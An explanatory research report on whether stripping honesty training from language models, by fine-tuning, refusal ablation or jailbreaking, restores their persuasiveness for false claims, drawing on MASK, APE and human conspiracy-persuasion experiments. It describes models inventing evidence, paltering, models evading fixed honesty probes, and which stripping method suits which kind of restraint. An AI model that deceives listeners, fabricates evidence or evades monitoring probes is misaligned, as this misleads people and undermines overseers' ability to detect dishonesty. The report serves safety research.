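# Stripping honesty training from language models to recover persuasion for false claims

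## Honesty training, persuasion and what it would mean to recover it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a persuasive case for almost any claim, including a false one. Developers train many of these models to be honest, and some of the trained models then argue poorly for claims they represent as false, or decline to argue for them at all. This restraint comes from training, so further training or the right input may remove it. How much persuasive power then returns is hard to measure, because several obvious metrics capture something else.

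### How models acquire restraint and lose it

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Because that writing includes sales talk and conspiracy theories, the model learns those along with facts and grammar. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes it more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

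Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards. Such versions matter later in this report because they are about as close as anyone gets to the same model without its restraint.

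Honesty training is the part of post-training that rewards a model for saying what it believes and admitting what it does not know. A developer can add honesty through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and someone else can remove it the same way. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that small amounts of bad training data can also remove honesty by accident.

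Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are public. A company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer if it keeps the weights private, but it can't recall them once they are public.

In this report, "stripping" means any change to a model or its input that removes trained restraint. Fine-tuning is one form. Another is refusal removal, which means editing the model's internals so that it stops declining requests (hobbyists call this abliteration, and researchers call it refusal-direction ablation). A third is jailbreaking, which leaves the weights unchanged and uses an input to get the model to do what it was trained to decline.

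### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty means not asserting what the model represents as false. Accuracy is whether a statement is true, whatever the model believes. A model that learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but inaccurate. It is dishonest if it learned the right date and gives a different one because the user would prefer it.

To tell these apart, one needs a way to identify what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts as a belief whatever the model answers consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. For a yes-or-no claim, the test asks a neutral question three times, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo, and then asks two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. Separately, the model gets a prompt that pressures it to lie about the same claim. This prompt may give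 it a job as a press officer, present a half-written article full of falsehoods, or simply request disinformation. A second language model determines which side of the claim each answer takes. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty if anything fell (−0.60). In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised MASK honesty in six of seven models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran, with no retraining. This taught the models no new facts, so the right answers were presumably already in them.

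Top scores on *MASK* have risen since 2025. The least dishonest model in the original paper's main comparison lied on about 27% of items, whereas the top honesty scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard are now around 96 out of 100. The score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers, refusals and cases where the model has no stable belief also raise it. Scale Labs put these at roughly 25 to 35% of responses. If stripping removed the refusals from a model that refuses a quarter of the pressure prompts, its honesty score could drop by up to 25 points even if its behaviour on every other prompt stayed the same.

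MASK also covers only explicit falsehoods. Paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are each true, does not register as lying.

It is also unclear whether writing propaganda on request is lying. The definition used by Ren and colleagues requires an intent that the receiver believe the statement, and their benchmark, MASK, builds that intent into its scenarios without checking for it in each answer. A user who requests a flat-Earth post usually knows the claim is false, but the post's readers may not, and the benchmark assesses honesty from the readers' position. This question arose with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scored lower on MASK than the company's other recent models. Its reasoning identified claims such as a faked moon landing as false, but it wrote the pieces anyway because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it towards doing so and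 the request looked "low-harm". Whether one calls that dishonest or just obliging, the lower score reflects more willingness to argue for false claims and does not show whether anyone would find the arguments convincing.

### Two examples of honesty training

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to deceive its conversation partner. In their main task, a seller tries to get a buyer to come to a house showing, and both are language models. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house, which the buyer has to ask about. They measured deception by belief misalignment, which is how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start, divided by the number of things the seller said. Because it is based on the buyer's beliefs,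 this measure can detect omissions and paltering (misleading someone with true statements), which a count of false statements misses. It also correlated better with human judgements of deceptiveness than such a count did (0.79 against 0.61, on 60 dialogues).

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with low misalignment as the goal, brought the score down to 0.11. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to the standard instruction-tuned model of the same family, which scored 0.49. But the training started from the base model, which scored 0.42, so the reduction from training was about 74%.

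Did honesty make the seller worse at selling? Its task reward was 0.40, against 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model, and it is tempting to read the gap as the price of honesty. The rest of the results make that reading shaky:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
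| Preference-style training for reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

A model trained only for reward also ended with a reward of 0.40, and it became no more honest. Supervised training on filtered dialogues cut misalignment to 0.25 without lowering the seller's reward. Some of the lost reward may therefore come from the training method rather than from honesty. Rewards also varied widely between conversations (most had a spread of 0.2 or more), and no human buyers took part.

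The other example works on the model's internals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the answer it is writing is dishonest. During fine-tuning, the probes score the model's answers, and training pushes the internal activity towards what they classify as honest. A separate penalty limits how much the model changes on ordinary requests. The probes need constant refitting as the model changes. In the paper's parallel experiments on harmful requests, models trained against fixed probes shifted their internal activity to evade the probes and continued to misbehave.

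The researchers applied this to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a test of 100 MASK items, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with a set of sixteen non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following held up. On requests for disinformation, the category closest to persuasion for a false claim, the single probe raised honesty from 0.17 to 0.50, and the non-linear set raised it only to 0.33. Judging by the category scores, this category seems to have had about a dozen items, too few to say much about which of the two methods works better there.

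In the sample answers, the original Qwen3-14B was asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, and it invented a whistleblower and a declassified memo. The trained version offered to help structure a persuasive argument, but insisted that the animal was real and laid out the fossil evidence. It put the number of specimens at "hundreds" and, a few lines later, at over 30, so honesty training had not made it accurate. When asked for a social media post with all the proofs that the Earth is flat, the trained version wrote one that listed the supposed proofs and rebutted them.

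The same paper tests whether refusal removal and hostile fine-tuning can undo probe training, but only on models trained against harmful requests, not on the honesty-trained Qwen.

### Three ways to lose an argument

Honesty training could weaken a model's case for a false claim in at least three ways, and someone trying to reverse the effect would use a different kind of stripping for each. The matches below are predictions based on what each kind of stripping changes, and experiments could overturn them.

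The simplest obstacle to persuasion is refusal. If the model declines to argue for a false claim, the listener's view presumably stays about where it was. Refusal removal is meant to stop the model from declining, and a jailbreak can do the same for one conversation. If refusal was the only obstacle, removing it should restore most of the lost persuasion, because the model kept its ability to argue.

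A model may instead argue the other side, as Qwen did with the dinosaur and the flat Earth. This is worse for persuasion than silence, since the listener may become more confident of the truth. Refusal removal looks like a poor fit because the model isn't refusing anything. Fine-tuning the model to stick to its assigned side, or using a jailbreak that holds it to a role, should work better. A system prompt may be enough for some models, judging by what Anthropic saw with Mythos 5.1.

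The subtlest case is a model that argues the assigned side using only true statements. It can point out that official accounts have been wrong before, or that a particular question remains open. Since the model already argues the side it was given, the remaining change is to make it willing to assert things it represents as false. Fine-tuning is the most likely way to do that, though a jailbreak that permits it to make things up might also work. However, a model that is good at misleading people with true statements may have lost very little persuasiveness through honesty training.

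MASK would count none of these as lying, so its honesty score does not distinguish them, but the compliance rate and the false-claim share together do. The compliance rate is the share of conversations in which the model argues for its assigned side, and it is low when the model refuses or switches sides. The false-claim share is the share of the model's checkable claims that a fact-check rates false. A model that nearly always complies and has a false-claim share near zero is arguing almost entirely with true statements.

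### The recovery fraction

Persuasion itself shows up only in listeners. Belief change is the shift in a person's stated confidence in a claim, on a scale of 0 to 100, from before to after a conversation. Count it as positive when the person moves towards the claim the model was assigned. Then take three averages, over the same claims and similar listeners: U for an unconstrained model, H for the honesty-trained one, and S for the honesty-trained model after stripping. The recovery fraction is

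R = (S − H) / (U − H)

The denominator is the persuasion that honesty training removed, and the numerator is how much of it stripping restored. R is 0 if stripping restored none of it and 1 if stripping restored all of it. R can be above 1 if the stripped model persuades better than the unconstrained one, or below 0 if stripping damaged the model and made it less persuasive.

In a made-up example, the unconstrained model moves people 12 points towards a false claim, the honesty-trained model moves them 4, and the stripped model moves them 10. Then R = (10 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 6/8 = 0.75, so stripping recovers three quarters of the lost persuasion.

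Quite different models could produce those figures. The honest model may have refused two thirds of the time and been as persuasive as ever in the remaining third, which gives an average of 4. Stripping may then have raised its compliance rate to five sixths, which gives 10. Or the honest model may have always complied but kept to true statements, and started making things up after stripping. R is 0.75 in both cases, so it should be reported with the compliance rate and the share of false claims.

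R can also be misleading when the honest model argues against the false claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that U is 12 and H is −6. A stripped model that leaves listeners' beliefs unchanged has S = 0, so R is 6/18, or about 0.33. By this measure, a third of the lost persuasion has been recovered, even though listeners believe the false claim no more than before.

R becomes unreliable when U and H are close, because each one-point error in S moves R by 1/(U − H). With a gap of 8 points, that is a tolerable 0.125. But if U is 12 and H is 11, a stripped model measured at 10 gives R = −1, which suggests stripping made the model less persuasive, while one measured at 13 gives R = 2, which suggests stripping recovered twice what was lost. Noise in a modest experiment on people could easily produce that three-point difference. If U and H are equal, the formula divides by zero. In these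 cases honesty training removed little or no measurable persuasion, so there is little or nothing to recover, and it makes sense to report S − H in points and leave R out.

U is usually the hardest of the three numbers to get. Outside researchers rarely have a helpful-only version of a commercial model, and a base model is a poor substitute because it also lacks the rest of the post-training. If researchers instead strip the model and treat the result as unconstrained, S and U become the same measurement, and R equals 1 by construction, however much the stripping restored. The same caution applies to the conspiracy experiments, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed.

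## GPT-4o with its safeguards removed

GPT-4o is a chatbot model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI keeps the weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through its own service. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used fine-tuning to make versions that almost never refuse requests. They and their colleagues then compared stripped and standard GPT-4o using a benchmark that counts how often each model tries to persuade a simulated user, and two experiments that measure how far each model moves real people's beliefs. Both models were good at convincing people of conspiracy theories, so the experiments are a weaker test of stripping than they first appear.

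### Counting attempts to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) because earlier tests measured only whether persuasion succeeded. A model that will argue for terrorism is a problem even if it argues badly, since the next listener may be more vulnerable and the next model more capable. APE therefore measures attempts, whether or not they succeed. A message counts as an attempt if it appears meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

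The test uses language models instead of human participants. One model, the persuader, is instructed to convince a user of a statement. Another plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the persuader's latest message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies explicit refusals. The 600 statements are split evenly into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would weaken human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as torture.

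Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judging model agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.66). The sample left out refusals as too easy and included extra rare cases, so the judge probably makes fewer mistakes on an ordinary run. It is much worse at judging degrees of effort. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to persuade at a given intensity out of 100, the judge identified the right number about 2% of the time. APE therefore records only whether a message attempts to persuade, so a weak paragraph and a strong one each count as one attempt.

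On the extreme topics, GPT-4o's refusals fell from roughly 10–40% before fine-tuning to 0–3% afterwards:

| Topic | Refusals, standard | Refusals, stripped | Attempts, standard | Attempts, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 16% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Human trafficking | 32% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Mass murder | 38% | 2% | 48% | 93% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 39% | 0% | 54% | 99% |
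| Torture | 9% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

In a separate comparison, the standard GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with acts like these, but tried to talk a simulated user into them in 59 of 100 conversations. In another run in the same paper, it did so in 64, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-4o much more thoroughly to refuse to help with a crime than to refuse to argue for one.

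Kowal and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on poor examples may learn their style as well as learning to comply, so that it argues for anything but argues badly. They adapted their procedure to keep the quality of the answers close to the original, and say that tests with people confirm it worked. If fine-tuning had made the stripped model worse at arguing, it might have persuaded people in the experiments no better than the standard model, even if safeguards had made the standard model less persuasive.

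The drop in refusals was also on topics unsuitable for those experiments. Removing the safeguards reduced real refusals on torture or trafficking, but no ethics board would let anyone test the resulting arguments on the public. Researchers can run the experiment with conspiracy theories and correct people afterwards, but GPT-4o rarely refused those to begin with. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) describes the original model's rate of attempting to persuade on conspiracy theories as nearly universal.

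Some other models would have been better subjects than GPT-4o. In March 2026, Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version of the benchmark in an open-source collection of model tests, reported first-message attempt rates on conspiracy theories of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 79% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and only 13% for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Comparing a stripped o4-mini with the original would show much more about recovery than testing GPT-4o can. Open-weight models look more like GPT-4o. In a five-week student project in early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov tested four of them on 100 conspiracy statements and found attempt rates of 85–100%.

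Newer models differ a good deal in how often they attempt persuasion. In the February 2026 update from Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted it on fewer than 10% of the extreme topics. They also declined to argue for conspiracy theories and for weakening control of AI 15–20% of the time, whereas earlier models from the same companies almost never declined. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly everything, though its rate on extreme topics was about 90% when it was set to reason little before answering and about 25% when it was set to reason a lot.

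Fine-tuning can also lead a model to argue for conspiracy theories without being told to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction to persuade from APE and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Before fine-tuning, it tried to persuade the user of the conspiracy theory in 23% of conversations. They then fine-tuned it on about a thousand arguments for harmless claims, after removing any that used deception, and the rate rose to 59%. On the extreme topics, it rose only from 0 to 4%. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a developer who only wants a more persuasive assistant could accidentally make it more likely to argue for conspiracy theories.

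None of these figures shows that anyone would believe the arguments. Automated tests that try to measure persuasive success have trouble separating it from willingness to persuade. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same fifteen models and found that the rankings barely agreed, with a mean rank correlation of 0.25 across the eight reliable tests (1 would mean identical rankings). Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine and last on another. Part of the reason is that refusals count as zero, so a capable model that declines to manipulate looks like a poor persuader. Uneven refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Removing such a model's safeguards could therefore raise its score a lot without improving its arguments.

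### The conspiracy experiments

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs of human listeners in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (titled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* in the July 2026 revision). They recruited American adults through an online survey marketplace and asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model screened the answers for real ambivalence. Participants then rated a one-sentence version of their theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered strictly between 25 and 75 could continue.

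The researchers wanted participants who were unsure about the theory, because unsure people can move either way. They could then randomly assign each participant to a model arguing that the theory was true, which they call "bunking", or one arguing that it was false, "debunking". If they had tried to convince sceptics and dissuade believers, they would have been comparing two different kinds of people.

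Each chat opened with the participant's own description of the theory. The prompt told the model to make the most compelling case it could for the theory, in the manner of a confident expert, and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. The debunking prompt was the same except that it told the model to argue against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and stop after two. Most sent four or five, and the typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes. Participants rated their belief again straight afterwards.

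Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had fine-tuned to minimise refusals while preserving its capability. The papers call this model "jailbroken", although the method was fine-tuning. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard August 2024 version of GPT-4o and OpenAI's default safety settings.

| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
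| Belief change when arguing for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Belief change when arguing against it | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Compliance rate when arguing for | 97% | 97% |
| False-claim share when arguing for | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| Words from the model per conversation | about 820 | about 1,250 |
| Belief after correction, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

These are large effects for five minutes of chat. One participant's belief in the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 in Study 1, after the model cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings. That case is extreme, but the average person moved more than a tenth of the scale in either direction. Neither study had a group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the movement in each row could come from discussing the theory at all. Comparing people who heard the case for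 the theory with those who heard the case against it avoids that problem, because they were assigned at random. The gap between them was about 26 points in Study 1 and 25 in Study 2.

The compliance rate comes from an APE-style judge that rated the model's first substantive message, so a model that promoted a theory at first and later stopped would still count as compliant. Kowal and colleagues found that persuasion attempts became less frequent over ten rounds of simulated conversation, but most of the chats measured here were half that long.

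To calculate the share of false claims, the study used a language model to split each reply into separate factual claims. Other classifiers kept the claims that were concrete enough to check and supported the assigned side, typically 10 to 20 per conversation. Sonar Pro, Perplexity's web-searching model, then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and those scoring under 40 counted as false. Errors by the fact-checking model could shift the percentages, but they should affect both versions of GPT-4o similarly.

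### Little restraint to strip

When arguing for a conspiracy theory, the stripped model moved people 1.74 points further than the standard one, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9. The interval includes zero, so stripping may not have made the model more persuasive. Even if the true difference were 3.9 points, the standard model would have been about 70% as persuasive as the stripped one.

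The stripped model is persuasive, but there is little sign that standard GPT-4o had lost any persuasiveness to recover. Standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same as the stripped version, and 22.8% of its supporting claims were false. If its training had made it reluctant to promote conspiracy theories, one of those figures should be different.

The recovery fraction is not useful either, because the researchers had no unconstrained GPT-4o other than the one they had stripped. The usable result is the difference S − H, which is 1.74 points.

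The prompt may have contributed to the lack of restraint, because it gave both models permission to invent evidence. In a later study in the paper, GPT-4o did much worse at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate arguments. So the standard model may have some inclination to stick to the facts that this prompt overrode without any fine-tuning.

The comparison between the two models is also weaker than the one between bunking and debunking, because Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to the stripped or the standard model. Both samples had an average age of about 59 and were a little over half female and at least 85% white. But one of them could have contained more persuadable people, or people who picked more plausible theories, and a difference of 1.74 points is small enough for that to matter.

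The stripped version also wrote about a third fewer words per conversation. Costello and colleagues think that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant-looking evidence. If so, the shorter answers may have made the stripped model less persuasive and hidden part of the gain from removing its safeguards. Debunking offers a rough check, because no safeguard should stop a model from arguing against a conspiracy theory, and the stripped model did 0.8 points worse at it than the standard one. If shorter or poorer answers reduced its persuasiveness by the same amount when it argued for conspiracy theories, the safeguards had been suppressing about 2.5 points of persuasion rather than 1.7. That is still a small part of a 12-point effect, and the estimate is noisier than either of the numbers used to calculate it.

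The stripped model also made a higher share of false claims (11.8%) than the standard model when arguing against conspiracy theories. This makes it hard to attribute the rise in false claims during bunking, from 22.8% to 26.5%, to a renewed willingness to lie specifically in support of falsehoods. Fine-tuning may have made the model less accurate overall, or more ready to make things up, which the debunking prompt also permitted.

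A difference of a few points in the share of false claims probably did not matter much to listeners. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2. Those conversations may have differed in other ways, such as which theory the participant had picked, so this evidence is only suggestive.

These experiments are also limited as evidence about honesty training, because honesty depends on what the model represents as false, and nobody tested what GPT-4o represented about each theory. Participants picked the theories themselves, and some of their choices, such as a laboratory origin for Covid-19, are contested rather than plainly wrong. Costello and colleagues treat conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence behind them. That is reasonable for a study of listeners, but it means an unknown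 share of the bunking conversations required no dishonesty from the model.

GPT-4o is an old model, which limits the result in two ways. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent frontier models shift political opinions more than real campaign advertisements do, whereas earlier work had found older models about as persuasive as advertisements. A newer model without restraint could therefore move people further than 13.6 points. Some newer models also have more restraint to remove, including GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them. Stripping adds under two points to GPT-4o, which is very weak evidence of how much it would add to a model like GPT-5.2.

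### Correcting the new beliefs

Every participant who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving the experiment. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Finally, they rated their belief a third time.

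After the correction, belief ended up below its starting level in both studies, by 5.81 points with the stripped model and 3.20 with the standard one. Conspiracy beliefs that a chatbot has just created therefore don't seem especially hard to correct.

The correction was tested under nearly ideal conditions. It came within minutes, reached everyone, and came from a model that had exact information about what the first one had said and why. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home gets none of that. It is also unclear how much the corrective conversation itself lowered belief, since simply telling people that they have probably just heard falsehoods might lower it a good deal. In Study 1, people who heard the case for a theory and then the correction finished only 5.8 points below their starting belief, while people who heard only the case against it finished 12.1 points below.

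The corrections also prevent researchers from testing how long the induced beliefs last. For debunking, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that after 2,190 believers talked to GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, their belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. A matching test for bunking would require leaving people misinformed for two months. The 13.6 and 11.9 points were measured just after the conversation ended, and the beliefs might have faded quickly or lasted as long as the effect of debunking.

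### Whether listeners favour the truth

A model's restraint would matter less if people were good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. The conspiracy experiments provide only weak evidence that they are. Bunking and debunking had similar average effects in both studies, though debunking produced large changes of mind more often. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for bunking.

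Participants in Study 1 thought better of the bunking model, which was misleading them, than of the debunking model. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84) and more of its information as new, and their trust in AI rose more. They already half believed the theories, so the bunking model was partly agreeing with them. The preference may not be reliable, because debunking scored higher on a combined rating in the revised paper's pooled analysis of all four studies. That result conflicts with the paper's discussion.

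Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked for a truth advantage using questions with definite answers, such as whether a billiard ball or an Earth scaled down to the same width is smoother. Participants chose between two answers and rated their confidence. On five of the questions, they then talked for up to five minutes with an advisor, usually a language model, assigned to argue for one of the answers, before answering again. The model (GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) was allowed to say false things.

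People learned little from experience with the advisor unless they were told the right answers. In the second experiment, which gave no such feedback, an advisor that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded people 89% of the time on the fifth question, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. In the first experiment, which gave feedback after every question, the figures were 61% and 95%. People can therefore learn to distrust a chatbot, but most still followed the bad one after its first four answers were shown to be wrong.

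To test whether truth itself helps, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model argued against the person's first answer and its track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. The model succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The fitted advantage for true answers grew with the person's confidence in their first answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%.

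Nearly all of the 17 points came from people who were confident in a correct answer. Among people who started with the right answer, the predicted chance of arguing them into the wrong one fell from 82% at medium confidence to 60% when they were 90% sure, so even high confidence was weak protection. People who were confidently wrong were only slightly harder to correct than those who were wrong but unsure. High confidence was also a poor guide to being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

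The finding fits the conspiracy experiments better than it first seems to, because the two studies measured confidence on different scales. Jones and colleagues used a scale from 0, a pure guess, to 100. On Costello and colleagues' scale, a pure guess is 50, so 75 is halfway to certainty, or roughly 50 on the other scale. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments started between 25 and 75, a range where Jones and colleagues' results predict a truth advantage of about a point or less, so bunking and debunking should have similar average effects, as they did. People who firmly reject a conspiracy theory might resist bunking better, but Studies 1 and 2 included no such people. Confidence may also work differently for beliefs that are part of people's identity, as beliefs about billiard balls rarely are.

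Human advisors seemed to benefit more than GPT-5 from being right. In the fourth experiment, people succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The difference in how much people and GPT-5 benefited was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because GPT-5 is better at defending a bad position. People did worst when they had to argue for a false answer that they had thought was false.

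Some of the models' truth advantage came from models abandoning their assigned answer partway through, rather than from how listeners responded. This happened in 8.0% of conversations where the model had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where it defended a true one. Models that gave up convinced the person 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise. Excluding these few conversations from the pooled data reduced the truth advantage to just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence became, if anything, stronger. Just under half of the cases involved one puzzle about sourdough starter, where the false answer is hard to defend without contradicting yourself. All the cases came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 did not give up once in 702 conversations.

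## Models that stay truthful when told to mislead

In the first two conspiracy experiments, the prompt allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence, and both versions of the model did so. In their third study, Costello and colleagues withdrew that permission and told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at arguing against them. Their fourth study restored the permission and tested four newer models, one of which, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories anyway. GPT-5.2 is therefore a far better test case than GPT-4o for measuring how much persuasiveness a model regains when its honesty training is stripped.

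### GPT-4o under a truth instruction

Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 818 new participants and a different prompt. The model still had to argue for or against the participant's theory, but now had to use only accurate and truthful arguments and aim to be both accurate and persuasive.

| Arguing for the theory | Study 2: free to invent evidence | Study 3: truth instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change | +11.9 | +4.55 |
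| Compliance rate | 97% | 85.2% |
| False-claim share | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Words from the model per conversation | about 1,250 | about 1,250 |

When told to argue against the theory, the model complied 99.5% of the time, and the effect on belief did not differ significantly from the effect in the earlier studies.

The debunking result is a useful check because Costello and colleagues again recruited the samples separately and did not preregister Study 3, so they treat all its results as exploratory. The new participants were younger, 48 on average against 59. If they had been harder to persuade, debunking should have become weaker too. When the researchers pooled all four studies, age had no reliable connection with how far people moved. The model also wrote about as much as before, so shorter answers can't explain the drop.

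The model did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to, about 60 in all. Costello and colleagues read these conversations and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations (confidence interval 7.9 to 21.0), compared with 12.9 points when standard GPT-4o was told to debunk in Study 2.

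### Where the lost persuasion went

The truth instruction reduced the model's persuasion by about 7.4 points, from 11.9 to 4.55. Some of that drop came from conversations where the model didn't argue its side, and some came from weaker arguments when it did. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

Call the average belief change in the compliant conversations x. The overall average combines these with the non-compliant ones, in proportion to how common each was:

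4.55 = 0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4

x = (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

So when the model did argue for the theory, it moved people about 7.8 points. Weaker arguments account for about 4.1 points of the loss (11.9 minus 7.8), and non-compliance accounts for the other 3.3. Costello and colleagues did not publish this split, but they report that compliant conversations kept 64% of the standard model's effect. That is about 7.6 points, so the 7.8 estimate seems about right.

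The numbers support only a rough split of about half each, because the order of the subtraction affects the answer. If we first calculate the loss from non-compliance for a model with its original, stronger arguments, we get 3.9 points, which leaves 3.5 for weaker arguments. The calculation also ignores the 3% of conversations in which the standard model failed to comply in Study 2.

Removing refusals could restore at most the half of the loss that comes from non-compliance, and perhaps not much of that. The model mostly changed sides rather than refusing, and an edit that stops it from declining requests doesn't obviously stop it from following the evidence to the opposite conclusion. About 2.1 of the 3.3 points arise because these conversations lowered belief. Only about 1.2 are persuasion that the model would have achieved by arguing its assigned side as well as it did elsewhere. The other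 half of the loss has nothing to do with refusal, and recovering it would require getting the model to assert things it represents as false.

Recovering GPT-4o's persuasiveness for false claims doesn't require changing its weights. Study 2 is effectively Study 3 without the truth instruction and with permission to invent evidence, so anyone who controls the prompt can recover the full 7.4 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much persuasiveness a persuader loses by being truthful, but it provides no evidence of how difficult training can make it to remove that truthfulness.

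The 7.8 figure also has a selection problem. GPT-4o probably switched sides most often on theories with the fewest true facts in their favour, which would leave the more defensible ones among the compliant conversations. A model that argued truthfully for every theory might do worse than 7.8. Costello and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the compliant bunking conversations with only those debunking conversations in which the model would also have agreed to promote the theory. Bunking was 3.1 points weaker, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1. The analysis was exploratory and the interval barely excludes zero, so this is modest evidence that a truthful model has a harder time arguing for conspiracy theories even when it tries.

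### What a model can do with true statements

A truthful GPT-4o still moved people 7.8 points towards a conspiracy theory when it complied. Only about 6% of its supporting claims were false, and much of the remaining effect probably came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could present suggestive facts without their context, or pair true statements that together led the listener to a false conclusion.

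The Kennedy assassination, a popular choice among participants, shows how easily a model can mislead with true statements. The model can say that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that there was probably a conspiracy, but omit that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a National Academy of Sciences panel later rejected as evidence. A fact-checker who goes through the argument claim by claim will find nothing false. Costello and colleagues suspect that automated deception monitors would have the same trouble.

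The drop in false claims may not fully explain why the arguments got weaker. In the quarter of Study 3 conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points, compared with 10.7 and 11.5 points in the same quarter of the first two studies. If false statements accounted for all the extra persuasion, conversations with few of them should have been about equally persuasive in every study. A model told to be truthful may also add caveats and context, which help the listener resist. Or the most accurate quarter in Study 3 may have been more accurate than the most accurate quarter in the other two. With 94 conversations in that group, it's hard to tell.

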